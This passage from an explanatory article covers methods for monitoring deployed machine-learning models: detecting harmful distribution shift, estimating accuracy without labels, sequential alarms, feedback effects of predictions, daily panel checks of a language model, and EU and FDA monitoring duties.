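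The tests also flagged harmless shifts. Photographs of objects from new angles differed clearly from the originals, but the classifier was just as accurate on them. Even the official training and test sets of digits differed, because people had drawn the sixes slightly differently. To separate harmful shifts from harmless ones, Rabanser and colleagues suggest labelling the new images that look least like the old ones and checking the classifier's accuracy on those. This takes far fewer labels than checking every new image, but it could exaggerate the harm if the selected images are the hardest to classify.

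A later method, in *Failing Conceptually* (2021), looks for changes in features people can name. It detected shifts as well as or better than the earlier methods and also identified which features had changed. This helps a developer decide what new data to collect.

### Estimating accuracy without labels

A classifier usually gives a confidence with each answer. If it is well calibrated, answers with 80% confidence are right 80% of the time, so its average confidence estimates its accuracy. Suppose the music service's model has 95% confidence in its predictions for regular listeners and 80% for occasional ones. When the mix moves to half and half, the average confidence falls from 93.5% to 87.5%, which matches the true accuracy. When the rival opens, the average confidence stays at 93.5% while the true accuracy falls to 71%.

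Confidence can also mislead when only the mix of inputs changes (covariate shift). A model may be calibrated on average because its overconfidence about some cases offsets its underconfidence about others, and these errors no longer cancel out if one kind of case becomes more common. *Expectation Consistency Loss* (2026) notes that models calibrated on their original data often give unreliable confidence under covariate shift. *Temperature Scaling Is Not Enough* (2026) cites earlier experiments in which calibration got worse even where accuracy partly held up.

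*Label-Free Performance Estimation of Deep Learning Based Radar Detectors in Time-Varying Environments* (2026) tested ways to estimate a radar detector's performance without labelled data. Estimates based on the model's average confidence were more sensitive to changes in the mix of its answers than estimates from a method that used the mix of true answers in the training data as a reference. Most of the second method's estimates were off by less than ten percentage points, but its fixed reference could mislead if the mix of true answers changed.

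The reliable remedy is to label some production cases, as *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift* (2026) also recommends. Even a modest audit can catch a large fall in accuracy. If the music service waited for the outcomes of 200 random subscribers, it would measure an accuracy of about 71%, give or take six points, and would know that the model was no longer achieving its original 93.5%.

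### Separating changed customers from broken data

The same drift can have different causes. A music service may record less listening because users are listening less, which makes them more likely to leave. Or its software may fail to match some users to their listening records and fill in zeros, which doesn't make those users any more likely to leave.

Leest and colleagues tested how accurately two existing estimators could estimate a model's F1 score under both problems. The F1 score combines the share of departing users a model finds with the share of its warnings that are right, on a scale from 0 to 1. One estimator gives more weight to old cases that resemble the new ones. It was off by only 0.01 when behaviour changed, but by 0.16 when the records failed to match, which was worse than the 0.09 error from assuming that nothing had changed. The other estimator assumes that the recorded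 inputs have changed but people's decisions haven't. It was off by 0.41 when behaviour changed and by 0.05 when the records failed to match.

Their own method, counterfactual model testing, reproduces both changes on old data whose outcomes are known:

1. Find which data faults are present, for example from a log showing that 60% of ages are now missing.
2. Introduce the same faults into the old data.
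3. Weight the old cases to match today's customers, using only inputs that the faults haven't affected.
4. Run the model on the altered data and score it against the known outcomes.

To estimate the benefit of repairing one fault, the developer runs the test again without that fault and compares the scores.

The researchers tested this on real datasets with simulated faults. When inputs were missing in the subscription data, the method's estimate of accuracy was off by 3.0 percentage points on average, compared with 4.9 for weighting alone and 13.5 for assuming no change. It was usually the best method, but assuming no change did slightly better on one measure of performance for loan defaults with missing inputs.

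In a simulated twelve weeks of monitoring, with true outcomes arriving after 37 days, the method also helped to choose repairs. In week 6, restoring the many missing user profiles would have helped little, while correcting a faulty payment category would have helped most. In week 8, the method missed a sharp fall in performance when the share of subscribers leaving nearly doubled. The cause is unclear, but the method assumes that similar customers still behave as they did before, so it can't detect every concept shift.

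The experiments mostly assumed that engineers had already identified every fault, and the estimates got worse as more faults went unidentified. Leest and colleagues have not yet tested the method on a company's real incidents.

### Alarms that allow for constant checking

Repeated checks make false alarms more likely during monitoring, as they do in a canary release. *When Your Model Stops Working* (2026) notes that several widely used drift detectors have no guarantee against false alarms when used for continuous monitoring.

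Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, designed an alarm that has such a guarantee and ignores harmless drift. The developer chooses a tolerance, such as a rise of five percentage points in the error rate. From the test set, the developer calculates an upper limit, U, on the original error rate. From labelled production cases, the developer keeps updating a lower limit, L, on the average error rate since release, with a margin that remains valid at every look. The alarm sounds when

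L > U + tolerance

If the average error never rises by more than the tolerance, the chance of ever raising a false alarm is at most δ, which the developer chooses. This holds for any kind of shift, as long as the cases are independent and the error measure has fixed limits.

One experiment tested several changes to handwritten digits. Only moving the digits within the image consistently triggered the alarm, though this change probably looks the least harmful to a person.

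The alarm can miss moderate harm if the original test was small. Suppose a model was wrong on 10% of 1,000 test cases and the margin is 2.5 points, as in one of the researchers' simulations. If the developer tolerates a rise of five points, the alarm goes off only when there is convincing evidence of an error rate above 17.5%. A true rate of 16% exceeds the developer's tolerance but would probably never set off the alarm.

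Averaging over the whole period since release also slows the alarm's response to a late change. If the error rate is 10% for 300 days and then jumps to 25%, the average takes another 300 days to reach 17.5%. Podkopaev and Ramdas describe starting a new test at every step and raising the alarm as soon as any test detects a change. This gives a much weaker guarantee, because the average wait for a false alarm is only guaranteed to be at least 1/δ steps, or 20 steps for a δ of 5%. A smaller δ makes false alarms rarer but also delays real ones. *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* (2023) uses a related approach, in which larger increases in error bring quicker alarms.

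All these alarms need true outcomes. *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels* (Amoukou, Bewley and colleagues, 2024) replaces them with a second model that predicts where the first will make large errors. The alarm sounds when the share of predictions flagged by the second model rises too far. The method's guarantee holds only if the second model doesn't wrongly flag good predictions more often than it did on the original data, which nobody can check without the true outcomes.

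The method was tested on models that predicted incomes from US census data, by applying each model to data from other states and later years. It detected 48% of the harmful shifts, and about 2% of its alarms were false. A simpler version that tracked the average predicted error detected only 1% of the harmful shifts. A developer could therefore take the better version's alarms seriously, but the absence of an alarm would be little reassurance.

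Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, combine a few true labels with many made by another model. Suppose an automated grader judges 12% of 10,000 answers to be wrong. People check 200 other answers and find 16% wrong, where the grader finds 11%. The corrected estimate is

12% + (16% − 11%) = 17%

The correction makes the estimate right on average however poor the grader is, though a poor grader leaves a wider margin of error.

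In tests, the method gave warnings only slightly earlier than an alarm that used the true labels alone. When Zhang and colleagues gave a language model harder questions, its average error passed the limit at step 280. Their alarm sounded at about step 500, and the alarm using only true labels sounded at 530. They accepted up to a 25% chance of a false alarm, and allowing a smaller chance would have made both alarms slower.

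### When a model changes the data that judge it

A useful warning can make a correct prediction look wrong, because the extra care it prompts may prevent the predicted outcome. Suppose a hospital model flags 1,000 of 10,000 patients, and 300 of those would deteriorate without extra care. Another 100 patients, whom the model does not flag, would also deteriorate. The model therefore catches 75% of the cases, and 30% of its warnings are right.

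If staff act on the warnings and prevent half of the 300 cases, the records will show only 150 deteriorations among the flagged patients. The model will seem to catch 150 of 250 cases, or 60%, and only 15% of its warnings will seem correct. An accuracy alarm might go off because the warnings had helped patients. Retraining on these records could produce a worse model, because it would learn to underestimate the danger to patients like those flagged.

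Decisions based on a model's predictions can also keep outcomes out of the data. A lender that rejects everyone its model rates as risky can see which approved borrowers default, but not which rejected applicants would have repaid.

A shadow run avoids these effects, as in one study of Epic's revised sepsis model. After release, the developer could keep the model from influencing decisions about a small random group. A lender might approve a few applicants it would normally reject, accepting some losses to get the information. Withholding a warning that probably helps patients is much harder to justify. A hospital can at least record which patients received extra care because of a warning, and not assume their outcomes would have been the same without the warning.

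### Monitoring a language model

Users often suspect that a company has quietly made its language model worse. One way to check is to ask the model the same questions every day. *We measured Opus 5.5 for 30 days. Here's what we found* (NinjaHawk, 2026) describes an independent project that did this with Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, starting about two and a half days after its release.

The project first asked the model 2,336 questions four times each. About 97% of them were useless for detecting small changes because the model got them either always right or always wrong. The project kept 78 questions, nearly all of which the model got right on some tries and wrong on others, and asked them every day. Accuracy was 58.4% in the first ten days, 59.2% in the next ten and 57.1% in the ten after that.

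Neither change was significant, but the panel could reliably detect only changes of about 6.6 points between ten-day periods. The panel was more sensitive than that figure suggests, because it consisted of borderline questions. If accuracy fell by 6.6 points on those questions alone, accuracy on the original 2,336 questions would fall by about 0.2 points.

The project also made deliberate changes to test whether the panel would detect them. Replacing Opus 5.5 with the older Opus 5 lowered accuracy by 3.8 points, with a standard error of 6.3, so the difference was too small to detect reliably with this shorter test. Setting the model to its lowest reasoning effort lowered accuracy by 8.3 points, with a standard error of 4.5, and cut the length of its output by 62%. If a company secretly reduced effort, shorter outputs might therefore reveal the change well before accuracy clearly fell.

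Choosing borderline questions brought some flawed ones into the panel. Of the 80 that NinjaHawk reviewed, eight had answer keys that looked wrong and about 30 were ambiguous. The project kept the panel unchanged because removing questions after seeing the results could have biased the comparison.

The panel used one version of Claude Code with fixed settings. This helps to isolate changes in the model, but it would miss faults in newer versions of Claude Code, such as those Anthropic had in spring 2026.

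Automated graders can cover more of what users do by scoring a sample of real conversations, as OpenAI did to check its forecasts. People need to check some of those conversations so that the developer can correct the grader's errors, as Zhang and colleagues do. If the developer changes the grader, it has to regrade some old conversations, or it may mistake a stricter grader for a worse model.

User reports cover situations that no test includes, but they are hard to interpret. Suppose a product receives 100 complaints on a normal day and a fault adds ten. If people complain independently, chance alone moves the daily total by about ten either way, so the fault is hard to detect from one day's count. Over ten days, the fault would add 100 complaints to an expected 1,000, about three times the usual variation. But one popular post can prompt hundreds of complaints, and a successful launch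 also increases complaints by bringing in more users.

Users' impressions can also change when the model doesn't. NinjaHawk describes a familiar pattern of excitement in the first week or two, followed by complaints. Some users may be discovering limitations that were always there. Others adopt a model after an unusually good first session, and on average find later sessions worse. Developers could reduce these problems by regularly asking a random sample of users to rate a recent answer and comparing ratings between versions.

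### Legal duties to monitor

The European Union's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to follow a written plan for collecting and analysing data on the systems' performance throughout their lifetime. Providers must report a serious incident within 15 days of learning of it, or sooner in the most severe cases. Developers of high-risk systems that keep learning after release must also limit the risk of feedback loops, in which biased outputs affect later inputs.

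These duties do not apply yet. An amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026 moved the start of the rules for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The earlier date applies to sensitive uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and the later one to AI in products that other EU safety laws cover.

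In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) requires makers of medical devices to report deaths, serious injuries and certain malfunctions, usually within 30 days, or within five working days if urgent action is needed to prevent serious harm. Since 2 February 2026, the FDA's quality rules have also incorporated an international standard that requires makers to gather and review information about devices in use.

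Neither FDA rule prescribes how to track a model's accuracy, although the FDA can require studies of particular devices after they reach the market. The agency recommended in draft guidance from January 2025 that makers of AI devices plan how they will monitor performance. Incident reports are a poor substitute for monitoring because someone must first suspect that the device contributed to the harm. If a model gradually misses more tumours, each missed case may look like an ordinary diagnostic error.
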